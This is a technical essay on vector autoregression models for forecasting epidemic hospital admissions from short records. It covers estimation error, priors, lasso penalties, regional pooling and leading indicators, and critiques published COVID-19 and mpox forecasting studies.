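Hospitals usually need to plan more than a day ahead, and errors in estimated coefficients matter more at longer horizons. Suppose the logarithm of admissions is a random walk with constant average growth, so that the daily growth rate is the only coefficient to estimate. Over $h$ days, innovations with daily variance $\sigma^2$ add $h\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error. An error in the estimated growth rate repeats every day, so with $T$ days of data it adds $h^2\sigma^2/T$. Estimating the growth rate therefore increases the expected squared error by a fraction $h/T$. With 300 days of data, the increase is 0.3% for a forecast one day ahead and 4.7% for two weeks ahead.

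Estimating the weights can add a smaller or larger percentage to the squared forecast error at longer horizons, depending on how persistent the series are. In the textbook's example of investment, income and consumption, with two lags and 73 quarters, estimation adds 9.6% one quarter ahead but only about 6% two quarters ahead. Those growth rates have little persistence, so the forecasts soon return to the average whatever the weights are. For a more persistent series, a single stationary one with a daily weight of 0.95, estimating that weight from 300 days adds 0.3% after one day and 2.2% after 14.

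Estimating the coefficients adds slightly more forecast error when a series has a unit root, meaning that it wanders like a random walk. *Forecasting unstable processes* adds up the extra squared error from estimation over successive one-step forecasts of a single series with $p$ lags. The total is about $(p+d)\sigma^2\ln T$, where $d$ is 1 if the series has a unit root and 0 otherwise, so a unit root adds about as much error as one extra lag. Differencing can avoid this extra error, but in the paper's simulations, imposing a unit root where there was none badly damaged long-range forecasts, while choosing the wrong number of lags made little difference.

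Estimation error does even more harm when the model is fitted to raw counts that grow exponentially. Samaranayake and Hasza show that as the record gets longer, forecasts with estimated coefficients become as accurate as forecasts with known ones, except when the process is explosive. In that case the estimate of the growth factor becomes more precise, but the model multiplies the remaining error in the estimate by ever larger counts. For a single series that grows by 3% a day, with innovations of constant size, this adds $1.03^2-1$, or about 6%, to the squared error one day ahead. Estimating the coefficient from 16 days of stationary data would add about as much, but here a longer record does not reduce the added error. Taking logarithms solves this problem.

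### Bias towards the average

Least squares also tends to underestimate persistence in short records because it measures each value against an average computed from the same slowly moving values. The series therefore appears to return to its average sooner than it really does.

More series make this bias worse. Take $K$ unrelated series, each of which depends only on its own previous value with weight $\varphi$, and fit a one-lag VAR to all of them. By a standard approximation, the estimate of each $\varphi$ is too low by an average of

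$$\frac{1+(K+2)\varphi}{T}$$

With a true weight of 0.95, half of any disturbance remains after 13.5 days. The average estimate from 300 days of data implies a half-life of 10.7 days with one series, 9.7 with three and 8.8 with five. If the series are growth rates, the model will predict that an unusually fast rise slows sooner than it does.

This approximation fails at a unit root. In *The finite-sample effects of VAR dimensions on OLS bias, OLS variance*, Lawford and Stamatogiannis used simulations to measure how the bias and variance of least squares depend on the number of series when every series is a random walk, including in models with unnecessary terms. They write that relatively little is known about how VAR estimates behave in finite samples.

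### How much evidence 300 days contain

If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.95, 300 days determine a series' average about as precisely as eight independent values would. Estimates of the lag weights do not necessarily lose precision in the same way. As long as the innovations are independent, each day adds new evidence about how the series respond to one another, and the formula $m/T$ already accounts for the persistence of the series.

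But in an epidemic, the innovations are unlikely to be independent. After a new variant arrives or testing rules change, a model may forecast too low for many days in a row. Suppose that errors in the admissions equation have a correlation of 0.3 from one day to the next, and cases a correlation of 0.95. For a regressor unrelated to those errors, the usual approximation multiplies the variance of its estimated weight by

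$$\frac{1+0.3\times0.95}{1-0.3\times0.95}=1.8$$

The 300 days then provide about as much information as 167 would otherwise. If the errors are also related to past admissions, the estimates become biased, and more days like these will not remove the bias.

Even 167 may be too high for the periods around peaks, which matter most, because the record contains only two or three peaks. Forty days of steady growth between them help to estimate the response to growth, but add almost no information about how growth turns into decline.

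### Weekly totals have the same problem

A weekly model needs far fewer lags than a daily one, but it also has fewer observations. Three hundred days contain 42 full weeks, and two weekly lags leave 40 rows. With three series, each equation has seven coefficients. The table compares this with daily models of the same 300 days, after setting aside the first 14 days for lags.

| Model | Usable rows | Coefficients per equation | Squared error ÷ error with known coefficients | Squared error ÷ training error |
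|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, 14 lags | 286 | 43 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Daily, 14 lags and day-of-week terms | 286 | 49 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Weekly, 2 lags | 40 | 7 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| Weekly, 3 lags | 39 | 10 | 1.26 | 1.69 |

Summing daily data into weekly totals divides both the rows and the lags by seven, so the number of lag weights per row hardly changes. The constant uses a larger share of the data, since the model now has to estimate it from 40 values instead of 286. Using weekly changes instead of levels would remove one more row.

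Weekly totals do remove the weekday pattern without extra coefficients, and a two-week forecast takes two steps instead of 14, so errors in the weights build up over fewer steps. But a weekly model can't distinguish a delay of three days from one of six, and it can't use the latest few days of data until the week is complete.

### Why the intervals come out too narrow

The usual forecast interval for a VAR allows for future innovations but ignores error in the estimated coefficients. It can also understate the size of the innovations, because the residuals in the training data are smaller than the true innovations on average. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by $T-m$ instead of $T$ corrects for this. Stata's VAR command divides by $T$ unless the user asks for the correction.

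If the innovations are normal and the intervals ignore both problems, one-step 95% intervals for three series and 300 days of data will contain about 93% of outcomes with seven lags, 91% with 14 and 89% with 21. With five series and 21 lags, they will contain about 82%.

Software differs in whether its forecast intervals account for uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. According to the manual for Stata's *fcast compute*, the standard VAR intervals include a term for this uncertainty. The intervals it simulates by redrawing residuals, and its intervals for vector error correction models, omit that term and so treat the coefficients as known.

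In his textbook, Lütkepohl tests the correction on 1,000 simulated records of two series with two lags. With 30 observations, 95% intervals that ignored coefficient uncertainty contained about 90% of outcomes, and the correction raised this to about 93%. With 100 observations the correction hardly mattered, because the uncorrected intervals already contained about 94%. With five coefficients per equation, the 30-observation case has slightly fewer observations per coefficient than a model of three series with 14 lags and 300 days of data.

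In *Prediction Intervals*, the statistician Chris Chatfield (1998) argues that error in estimating the parameters normally does less damage than choosing the wrong model or having outliers in the data, and that treating the estimates as true values is usually adequate. The exception is samples smaller than about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters and long horizons. Estimating 43 coefficients from 300 days leaves about seven days per coefficient, the same as estimating seven from 49 days, so a 300-day record may be less safe than its length suggests.

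Evidence from much smaller models supports Chatfield's wider point. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, an article by the forecaster Rob Hyndman reposted on R-bloggers, reports that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes. Exponential smoothing forecasts a single series from weighted averages of its past and has few parameters, so errors in estimating them probably explain little of the shortfall. A VAR's intervals can likewise be too narrow even after correcting for errors in its estimated coefficients.

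### Five series and eight lags in the United States

Wang, Zhou and Chen (2021), in *A Vector Autoregression Prediction Model for COVID-19 Outbreak*, forecast daily COVID-19 cases in the United States with a much larger model than their data could easily support. The data cover 245 days, from 25 March to 24 November 2020. The model's five series are daily cases, cumulative deaths, cumulative recoveries, and the temperature and humidity in Washington, D.C., which represent the weather of the whole country.

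With eight lags, each equation has 41 coefficients, so the model has 205 coefficients in total. For the 237 usable days, the formulas give a squared error 1.17 times what it would be with known coefficients and 1.42 times the training error. Wang and colleagues used several information criteria to choose the lag order. One of them, BIC, was lowest at two lags, which would have needed only 11 coefficients per equation.

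Some of the coefficients had little justification. Cumulative deaths and humidity had correlations of only 0.07 and 0.02 with daily cases, but Wang and colleagues kept both because earlier medical studies had linked them to disease. Together they add 16 weights to the equation for cases. Another 48 weights describe how cases, deaths and recoveries affect the weather. These do not change the forecast of tomorrow's cases, but they affect longer-range case forecasts through the forecasts of temperature and humidity. Lütkepohl warns that modelling every variable jointly often leads to imprecise estimates and poor forecasts, and suggests leaving some unmodelled where the context allows.

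Combining daily cases with cumulative deaths creates another problem: a cumulative count never falls, so the model can use it as a substitute for a time trend and carry that trend into the forecast. Neighbouring lags of the count also differ by only one day's deaths, so least squares can hardly separate their weights. The useful information, whether deaths are rising or falling, is in the small differences between those lags, whereas daily deaths would show it directly.

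Wang and colleagues justified the combination with a test for cointegration. They said a VAR requires cointegration, but a VAR in stationary series does not. Their test results are also hard to interpret, because they report statistics between 0.04 and 0.09 as highly significant, whereas the usual form of the Engle–Granger test finds cointegration only when the statistic is below about −3.3.

Wang and colleagues then checked the model on past 30-day periods, which they call "internal validation". It is unclear which data they held out. The text starts the three periods on 2 July, 21 August and 6 September, but the table lists November outcomes for the third, which a 30-day forecast from 6 September could not reach. They also don't say whether they re-estimated the model for each period. If they estimated it once from the whole record, they fitted it to the same outcomes it was supposed to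 predict.

The widths of the intervals suggest that the model was re-estimated between forecasts. The 95% interval one week ahead is 11,753 cases wide for the forecast from 2 July and 29,995 wide for the one from 24 November. An ordinary interval from a single set of estimates would have the same width at the same horizon. If the model was re-estimated, the July forecast rested on only about 92 usable days for 41 coefficients per equation. The simple formula then puts the squared error at 1.45 times its value with known coefficients, and the formula for independent normal draws puts it at 1.82 times. The choice of variables and lags was apparently still based on the whole record.

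The table compares forecasts with outcomes on 12 dates. Three outcomes lie outside the 95% intervals, all above the upper limit (1 September, 10 November and 17 November). Wang and colleagues acknowledge the two November misses, of about 10,800 and 13,800 cases, but count them as within the interval because they were not far outside it. If the intervals were correct and the 12 outcomes were independent, the probability of three or more misses would be about 2%. But the outcomes come from only three periods, and errors within a period tend to be correlated, so the evidence against the intervals is weaker than that.

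The large number of coefficients may not be the main reason for the misses. All four July outcomes were inside their intervals, even though the July model probably had the least data. Wang and colleagues also used raw counts, whose errors grow with the size of the epidemic, so a model fitted mostly to the smaller numbers of spring and summer would give intervals too narrow for November. They suggest Halloween gatherings as a cause. They describe the VAR as better than a single-series ARIMA model, but they report no forecasts from an ARIMA model or from the 11-coefficient version.

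## Can restrictions, priors and penalties make the model work in short samples?

When a record is too short to estimate every weight well, the modeller can add outside information. Knowledge of the disease may justify setting some weights to zero. A modeller who believes only that most weights are small can use a prior that favours small values, and one who believes only that many are negligible can use a lasso penalty. All three methods make the estimates more stable, but they can also remove a real effect, such as the link between positive tests and hospital admissions several days later.

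### Setting weights to zero

A VAR of cases and admissions with 14 daily lags has 58 coefficients. If admissions can depend on past cases but cases cannot depend on past admissions, as in the models of Reich and colleagues, the cases equation loses 14 weights and 44 coefficients remain. With deaths as a third series, the modeller can extend this restriction along the course of the illness, from cases to admissions to deaths. The table gives the number of coefficients when each series depends on its own past and that of either all earlier stages or only the stage just before it.

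| Equation | No restrictions | All earlier stages | Previous stage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 43 | 15 | 15 |
| Admissions | 43 | 29 | 29 |
| Deaths | 43 | 43 | 29 |
| Total | 129 | 87 | 73 |

With 300 usable days, estimating 43 coefficients adds about 14% to the squared error of a one-day forecast, compared with about 10% for 29 coefficients and 5% for 15.

In the two-series model, restricting the cases equation does not improve tomorrow's admissions forecast if each equation is fitted separately by least squares, because the admissions equation still has 29 coefficients. It does improve admissions forecasts at longer horizons, which depend on forecast cases. Generalised least squares, which fits both equations together, improves the admissions forecast slightly from the first day. If the innovations have a correlation of 0.5, it lowers the added error for admissions from 9.7% to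 about 8.5%.

Zero can also be the wrong value for a weight, because the weights in a VAR measure prediction, and admissions can help predict new cases without causing them. When test sites are full, the case count stops rising while infections continue to grow, and rising admissions may then be the best sign that more cases will follow. In this example, dropping past admissions improves the one-day forecast of cases only if including them would have reduced the innovation variance by less than about 4%.

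Known delays allow further restrictions. A modeller who believes that cases affect admissions after five to ten days can keep the six weights for those days instead of all 14. But the delay can shorten quickly, as it did in the UK in spring 2020, and a model with only those six weights could not have accounted for the change.

### The Minnesota prior

A *prior* describes which values of a weight are plausible before the modeller looks at the data. The estimate is a compromise between the prior and the data, and the data count for more as the record grows. The economist Robert Litterman developed the *Minnesota prior* for economic VARs around 1980. It assumes that a series' own past predicts it better than other series do, and that recent values predict it better than old ones.

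Each weight has a normal prior distribution. For series in levels, the mean is 1 for a series' own first lag and 0 for every other weight, so the starting point is a forecast of no change. The variance of the weight on lag $s$ of series $j$, in the equation for series $i$, is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(a^{(s)}_{ij}\big)=\frac{\lambda^2}{s^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

The *tightness* $\lambda$ controls the overall strength of the prior, and a smaller value means stronger shrinkage. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how fast the variance falls at longer lags. The last factor, the ratio of the innovation variances, adjusts for units. If the innovations have a standard deviation of 1,000 in daily cases and 50 in admissions, a plausible weight on cases in the admissions equation is a twentieth of what it would be for two series on the same scale.

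*Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) describes the traditional version, which uses a smaller $\lambda$ for cross-lags than for own lags. The software package presented in *BVAR* (Kuschnig and Vashold, 2021) uses the same $\lambda$ for both. In the paper's worked example, $\lambda$ starts at 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 2, so the prior standard deviation of an own-lag weight is 0.2 divided by the lag.

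The table shows what this means with 300 days of data, assuming that each lagged value is uncorrelated with the other regressors and has the same variance as the innovations. Under these assumptions, the estimate is a weighted average of the least-squares value and the prior mean. The last column applies to cross-lags with a tightness of 0.1.

| Lag in days | Prior standard deviation, own lag | Days of data the prior is worth | Weight on the data, own lag | Weight on the data, cross-lag |
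|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 25 | 92% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.100 | 100 | 75% | 43% |
| 7 | 0.029 | 1,225 | 20% | 6% |
| 14 | 0.014 | 4,900 | 6% | 2% |

With this prior, estimating the 43 coefficients in each equation of a model with three series and 14 lags adds about 3% to the squared error of a one-day forecast, instead of 14%. This holds if the true weights are about as small as the prior assumes.

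The prior mean matters too. Economists modelling growth rates usually centre the prior for every weight on zero because, as *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) explains, such data are generally not very persistent. Epidemic growth, however, is often persistent. Suppose this week's growth is on average 0.8 times last week's, and a modeller has 41 usable weeks. A prior centred on zero with a tightness of 0.2 would pull the estimate down to about 0.66. The model would then forecast that 28% of today's growth remains after three weeks, when the true figure is 51%. Centring the prior for the first own-lag weight on a value such as 0.7 would avoid most of this error.

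### Weekdays and delays in daily data

In daily epidemic data, the weekly reporting pattern makes some distant lags more informative than nearer ones. If least squares gives a weight of 0.30 to a series' own value seven days earlier, the prior in the table reduces it to 0.06. If the same weight falls on cases seven days earlier in the forecast of another series, the prior reduces it to 0.02, which removes nearly all of the early warning that cases were supposed to provide.

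The simplest way to handle weekday effects is to add day-of-week terms and shrink them very little. A weekly model also avoids the problem, and it suits the delays better because a one-week delay is then the first lag.

A modeller can also change the variance formula, for example by giving the own weight at lag 7 the same standard deviation as at lag 1. For the effect of cases on admissions, the variance could be largest at the expected delay and decrease at shorter and longer lags. Software may not offer these choices directly, but a modeller can also express a prior as *dummy observations*, which are artificial rows added to the data. If the innovations have a standard deviation of 0.1, a row in which the value seven days ago is 1, every other regressor is 0 and the outcome is 0.3 has the same effect as a prior with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1 for the weight at lag 7. Kuschnig and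 Vashold's package lets users add such rows.

Economists have adapted the prior to seasonal data in similar ways. Raynauld and Simonato (1993), in *Seasonal BVAR models*, extended Litterman's approach to series without seasonal adjustment. Doppelt (2023), in *Should Macroeconomists Use Seasonally Adjusted Time Series?*, criticises their version because it makes beliefs about seasonal movements hard to separate from beliefs about other movements. Doppelt proposes a prior that favours persistent seasonal patterns without imposing them. It also assumes that neighbouring seasons are similar, so data for January and March help to estimate February. That assumption suits months better than days of the week, because reporting can drop sharply between Friday and Saturday.

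### Choosing the tightness

A very small $\lambda$ leaves the estimates at their prior means, and a very large one gives the least-squares estimates. Kuschnig and Vashold list several ways to choose a value in between. Litterman picked the settings that gave the best forecasts over an earlier part of the record. Other economists have based the choice on the fit to the training data, with a safeguard against overfitting, or on the *marginal likelihood*.

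The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. It is also a record of one-step forecasts, because the probability of the whole series is the product of the probabilities of each value given the earlier ones:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid\lambda)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\lambda)$$

A prior that is too loose scores badly because its early forecasts are too vague, and one that is too tight scores badly because it misses real patterns. The modeller does not have to set any data aside to compute this score, which is useful when the record is short. However, the score covers forecasts of all the series together, only one step ahead, so it may favour a prior that suits tomorrow's cases over one that suits admissions in two weeks.

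Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri proposed treating $\lambda$ as another unknown with its own prior, so that the forecasts also reflect uncertainty about the tightness. Kuschnig and Vashold's example applies this approach to six quarterly series for the American economy. The value of $\lambda$ with the highest posterior probability was 1.51, far looser than the initial 0.2, although two additional priors also restrained the estimates. Keeping 0.2 would have shrunk the weights much more than those data supported.

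Evidence from economics generally favours estimating the prior's tightness from the data. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* cites strong support for estimating separate values for a variable's own lags and for the lags of other variables. According to *Large Hybrid Time-Varying Parameter VARs* (2022), a Minnesota prior with tightness chosen from the data forecasts better than many newer and more elaborate priors.

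### Six hospital units in Brazil

Martinez, Passos and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of very short-term forecast models for COVID-19 hospital-based surveillance*, used the BVAR package and its Minnesota prior to forecast confirmed COVID-19 cases in six units of a hospital complex in and around Ribeirão Preto, Brazil. They trained the model on only 26 weeks of data, from mid-March to mid-September 2020, and tested it on the next four weeks.

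They compared AIC for one to six lags and chose five, which leaves 21 usable weeks to estimate 31 coefficients per equation. Least squares would have no unique solution, so the forecasts depend heavily on the prior. The choice of lags is also doubtful. AIC fell from 880 at three lags to 626 at five, and the coefficients first outnumber the usable weeks at four lags. AICc, which corrects for short records, is undefined here beyond two lags.

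The prior also suited the data poorly. Martinez and colleagues modelled cumulative totals, and a forecast of no change in a cumulative total means no new cases. Cumulative totals cannot fall, but the model allowed them to and forecast falls for five of the six units. The emergency unit's total rose by 35 over the last three test weeks, while the forecast fell by about 5. The 95% forecast interval for the fourth week ran from 465 to 790, even though the unit had already recorded 620 cases three weeks earlier.

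The table gives the mean absolute percentage errors over all four test weeks. Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing, extends the recent trend of a single series. The last column gives Theil's U for the Bayesian VAR, where a value above 1 means the model does worse than assuming no change.

| Unit | Bayesian VAR | Holt's method | Theil's U, Bayesian VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.08 |
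| Américo Brasiliense | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.83 |
| Ribeirão Preto | 4.2% | 6.4% | 5.87 |
| Serrana | 2.2% | 5.9% | 1.36 |
| Women's health | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.23 |
| Emergency | 3.5% | 3.6% | 2.64 |

Over four weeks, the Bayesian VAR had a smaller error than Holt's method in four of the six units, but it was worse than a no-change forecast in five. Over the first three weeks alone, it had a smaller error than Holt's method in all six. The percentages are small mainly because the totals are large. Martinez and colleagues concluded that both methods are useful for one or two weeks ahead, but they tested only one forecast origin. They also did not include a single-series model with the same prior, so we cannot tell from the results whether linking the units helped.

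### The lasso and the order of lags

The lasso requires less outside knowledge than the Minnesota prior. It chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac12\sum_{t}\lVert y_t-\hat y_t\rVert^2+\kappa\sum_{i,j,s}\big|a^{(s)}_{ij}\big|$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the fitted value and $\kappa$ is the size of the penalty. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated regressors on the same scale, the lasso moves every least-squares weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.10, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and a weight of 0.08 disappears. The Minnesota prior would shrink both by a percentage and keep them.

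The standard lasso treats all lags alike, so a weight at lag 7 costs no more than one at lag 1. This suits weekly reporting and known delays, but it also gives chance correlations at distant lags the same opportunity. Nicholson and colleagues proposed hierarchical penalties that favour short lags. For the weights of one series in the equation of another, with three lags, their most flexible version is

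$$\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+a_3^2}+\sqrt{a_2^2+a_3^2}+|a_3|$$

A single nonzero weight of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the penalty at lag 1 but 0.9 at lag 3, because the lag 3 weight appears in all three terms. If the second term is zero, the weights at lags 2 and 3 are both zero. Each pair of series can therefore have its own maximum lag, so admissions could depend on three days of past admissions and ten days of past cases. A second version uses one maximum lag for each equation, and a third also gives a series' own lags priority over those of other series.

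Nicholson and colleagues chose $\kappa$ by rolling validation on one-step forecasts. They tested the penalties on simulated data and on 40 quarterly series for the American economy. The simulation in the table has 40 series, 195 observations and four true lags, with no pattern favouring a hierarchical penalty. The models could use up to 12 lags in the simulation and four in the real data. All figures are mean squared errors.

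| Method | Simulation | American data, 1 quarter ahead | American data, 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, own lags first | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.643 |
| Lasso | 0.487 | 0.510 | 0.651 |
| Bayesian VAR, tightness estimated | 0.493 | 0.685 | 0.728 |
| Least squares, lags chosen by AIC | 1.777 | 3.778 | 4.485 |
| Average of each series | 0.889 | 0.653 | 0.659 |

Least squares did worse than forecasting the average of each series, and both penalties did much better than least squares. But the best model's advantage over forecasting the average fell from 24% one quarter ahead to 2% eight quarters ahead.

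The Bayesian VAR did worse than the average on the American data, which seems to contradict the evidence from economics in its favour. One possible reason is that this version, developed by Giannone and colleagues and implemented in Kuschnig and Vashold's package, has no separate tightness setting for cross-lags. A Minnesota prior that shrinks cross-lags more strongly might therefore still work.

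The maximum lag affects the lasso more than the hierarchical penalties. In another simulation, with ten series and at most five true lags, the lasso's forecasts became much worse when Nicholson and colleagues allowed up to 25 or 50 lags, while those from the hierarchical penalties barely changed. *Interpretable Vector AutoRegressions with Exogenous Time Series* (2017) attributes this to the lasso selecting too many weights at high lags.

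A disadvantage of a hierarchical penalty for epidemics is that it cannot include lag 7 without the six lags before it. If admissions respond to cases only after a week, the model has to estimate seven weights to capture one effect.

### Mpox in eight American jurisdictions

Craddock, Wertheim and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions using Lasso Vector Autoregression*, applied a standard lasso with long lags to a very short record of mpox, a viral disease that spreads mainly through close physical contact. They used weekly cases from January 2023 to November 2024 in eight states, counties and cities, leaving out the 2022 outbreak. According to CDC's *Monkeypox Virus Surveillance*, American infections peaked at about 3,000 a week in 2022 and stayed below 150 a week throughout 2023. The eight places averaged between two and three cases a week each in 2023.

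The model uses 25 weekly lags because correlations between the places extended that far. Each equation therefore has 201 coefficients. The first forecast used only data from 2023, which left about 25 usable rows after differencing and setting aside the lags. The last forecast had about 70. A lasso generally keeps no more coefficients than there are rows, so in the first forecast it could keep at most about an eighth of the coefficients.

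Craddock and colleagues made 42 successive forecasts, each two weeks ahead, and refitted the model every week. They compared it with a lasso that uses only a place's own past and with a simple average of the last four weeks. Their main score is a *slope-weighted* root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t(\hat y_t-y_t)^2}{\sum_t w_t}},\qquad w_t=\max(\tilde y_t-\tilde y_{t-1},\,0)$$

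Here $\hat y_t$ is the forecast, $y_t$ is the outcome and $\tilde y_t$ is the smoothed number of cases. An error counts in proportion to how fast cases were rising, and not at all if they were flat or falling.

| Jurisdiction | Lasso VAR | Single-series lasso | Four-week average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 1.50 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Texas | 2.10 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| Los Angeles County | 1.95 | 2.60 | 2.70 |
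| Florida | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| Illinois | 2.10 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Georgia | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| San Diego County | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Washington state | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| All eight | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

The joint model's overall error was 12% lower than the single-series lasso's, a difference of a quarter of a case per week. Its error was lower in six places, with the largest reductions in Washington state and Los Angeles County, but higher in Florida and Georgia. Craddock and colleagues suggest that local transmission may matter more in Florida, where the state's own history might be enough for forecasting.

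Models that predict high numbers do better on this score, because a false alarm in a week when cases fall adds nothing to the error, while a missed rise adds a lot. The single-series lasso's forecasts were too low by an average of 0.56 cases in the weighted weeks, compared with 0.19 for the joint model. If the overall score pools all eight places, adding 0.56 to every single-series forecast would have lowered the lasso's error from 2.00 to 1.92, closing about a third of the gap with the joint model. An unweighted error would show whether the joint model also did better in the other weeks.

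The smoothing raises a more serious doubt, because it may have given the model counts that a health department would not yet have when making the forecast. Craddock and colleagues replaced the weekly counts with a centred four-week moving average, which mixes each week with one or two later weeks. The last training week is two weeks before the target, so its smoothed value could include cases from the week in between and even from the target week.

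Whether this happened depends on when they smoothed the data. If they recalculated the averages for every forecast using only the weeks available at the time, later data couldn't have affected the forecasts. But they describe smoothing the data before fitting the models and don't mention repeating it. Smoothing the whole record once would have made all the forecasts look better than they could have been in practice. It might also have favoured the joint model, which uses eight smoothed series instead of one.

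Craddock and colleagues also used the test weeks to choose the length of the moving average. They tried the raw counts and windows of two to five weeks, and kept the four-week window because it gave the joint model its lowest error over the same 42 forecasts. The reported error is therefore somewhat too low, even if no later data entered the training set.

#### From Illinois to San Diego

In the equation for San Diego County, the largest weights were on cases in Illinois 23 and 24 weeks earlier. Cases peaked in Illinois in April 2023 and February 2024, and in San Diego about 23 weeks later, in October 2023 and July 2024. Craddock and colleagues compared this link with the genomes of 29 virus samples from San Diego, which they grouped into five separate introductions of the virus.

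The largest group has 19 of the 29 samples, all from October and November 2023. The analysis gives a 72% probability that this virus came to San Diego directly from Illinois and a 27% probability that it came from elsewhere in California. In either case, it traces the group back to virus circulating in Illinois in April 2023. This is good evidence that descendants of the Illinois virus reached San Diego about six months later.

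It is much weaker evidence for a forecasting rule. The 2023 outbreak was already in the training data, so the real test of the 23-week lag was the rise in summer 2024. The joint model predicted that rise better than the other two methods. But the only group of more than one San Diego sample from 2024 probably came from Los Angeles County (69% probability), and Illinois is not among its likely immediate sources. That group has only four samples, while San Diego reported 77 cases in 2024 up to mid-November, so we can't tell from the genomes where most of the summer's infections came from.

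The matching peaks could easily be a coincidence. The San Diego equation has 175 possible weights on other places, and each smoothed series has only a few peaks, so some pair is likely to line up by chance. There is also no obvious reason for the virus to take 23 weeks every time it travels from Illinois to San Diego. Paredes, Liang and colleagues find that new introductions of the virus help sustain mpox in Los Angeles County (*Viral introductions and return to baseline sexual behaviors maintain low-level mpox incidence*). If San Diego is similar, its outbreaks may come from different places after different delays.

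Craddock and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction intervals may be too narrow. The calculation assumes that the errors of the two weekly steps are independent and leaves out the uncertainty about which weights to include. With 201 candidates and so few rows, that uncertainty is probably large.

### Sharing weights between regions

Pooling data from several regions can also provide more observations for estimating each weight. A full VAR of three indicators in seven regions, with seven lags, has 3,108 coefficients. If the modeller assumes that cases, admissions and deaths affect one another in the same way in every region, and that regions do not affect each other, the same 63 lag weights apply to all seven. A separate constant for each indicator in each region brings the total to 84.

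This *pooling* gives each equation seven times as many rows but less than seven times as much information, because the same waves and variants affect many regions at once. If both the innovations and the regressors have a correlation of 0.5 between regions, seven regions provide about as much information as 2.8 independent ones. Pooling also biases the estimates if the regions differ. For example, if patients in one region enter hospital five days after a test and those in another after nine, the shared weights will fit neither region well.

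A *network autoregression* pools the weights but keeps some influence between regions. Each region depends on its own past and on the average of its neighbours:

$$x_{i,t}=\mu_i+\sum_{s=1}^{p}\big(\alpha_s x_{i,t-s}+\beta_s \bar x_{N(i),t-s}\big)+e_{i,t}$$

Here $\bar x_{N(i),t-s}$ is the average value across region $i$'s neighbours $s$ weeks earlier. With the eight mpox jurisdictions and 25 lags, this model would have 58 coefficients in total, compared with 1,608 in the full VAR. But the modeller has to decide in advance which places are neighbours. Choosing them by geography would link San Diego with Los Angeles and leave out Illinois.

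Kim and Kim (2026), in *Bayesian Generalized Network Autoregressive Model with Structured Shrinkage and Persistence Priors*, combine this structure with a Minnesota-type prior. They also let regions differ by making each region's weight on its own past a shared value plus a regional deviation, and they estimate the typical size of the deviations from the data. In their simulations, the model forecast better than a Bayesian VAR and about as well as an ordinary network autoregression, without a separate search for the number of lags. They applied it to wind speeds, not to an epidemic. The model assumes that innovations in different places are independent, so it would understate the uncertainty in the national total when a new variant raises cases everywhere at once.

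Forecasts for regions that an epidemic reaches late can use data from regions it reached earlier. Medeiros, Street and colleagues (2021), in *Short-Term Covid-19 Forecast for Latecomers*, aligned countries by the number of days since their hundredth COVID-19 case. For each of 45 countries, a lasso selected others that were further along, and an error correction model used their data to forecast up to 14 days ahead. The model used only the latest 28 days of data.

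Averaged over the 14 horizons, this model had smaller errors than a single-series autoregression in 66% of the countries for deaths but only 51% for cases, which is no better than chance. Averaging the two models' forecasts worked better. In Portugal, the error for cases 14 days ahead was 3.94% with the averaged forecast, compared with 5.18% with the model that used other countries and 4.17% with the single-series model.

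## Do forecasts improve when other indicators are added?

A second indicator can improve a forecast of hospital admissions only if it changes before admissions do and is reported before admissions change. The time between the two changes also has to stay roughly the same from one wave to the next, because the model estimates it from past waves. COVID-19 indicators often failed at least one of these conditions, and most of the gains in accuracy were small.

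### What makes an indicator useful

An added indicator improves a forecast of admissions only if it predicts some of the variation in later admissions that past admissions do not. A high correlation with later admissions is not enough to show this. Suppose today's admissions have a correlation of 0.95 with admissions a week from now, and calls to a health line have a correlation of 0.9 with today's admissions. The calls can then have a correlation of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, with next week's admissions even if they add no information beyond today's admissions.

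Reporting delays shorten the lead time an early indicator provides. If calls rise ten days before admissions and the call figures take two days to arrive, the latest figures can help forecast admissions up to eight days ahead. Beyond that, a VAR has to use its own forecasts of calls, which contain errors.

Mellor, Overton and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the leading indicators of hospital admissions from COVID-19 across successive waves*, measured how far ahead of admissions other indicators moved in 121 English hospital trusts, during three Omicron waves between October 2021 and August 2022. Google searches and contacts with NHS 111, a non-emergency health line, led admissions by 5 to 20 days in most places. The best match for home tests and two phone apps ranged from a week before admissions to a week after.

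In the first of these waves, home-test results mostly trailed admissions. They led admissions most reliably during the growth phase of the next wave, when the link between 111 contacts and admissions weakened. A modeller who chose indicators after the first wave might have dropped home tests just before they became useful. The home-test figures were also published only once a week, so a lead of a few days could be lost before the figures came out. Mellor and colleagues smoothed every series before measuring the leads and did not test any forecasts.

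One indicator's lead over another can shorten even as their correlation rises. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*, a review of lessons from the pandemic, reports that virus levels in the wastewater of Ottawa, Canada, led hospital admissions by 10 to 14 days before mass vaccination, with a correlation of 0.81. Afterwards, the lead was only three or four days, although the correlation was 0.95.

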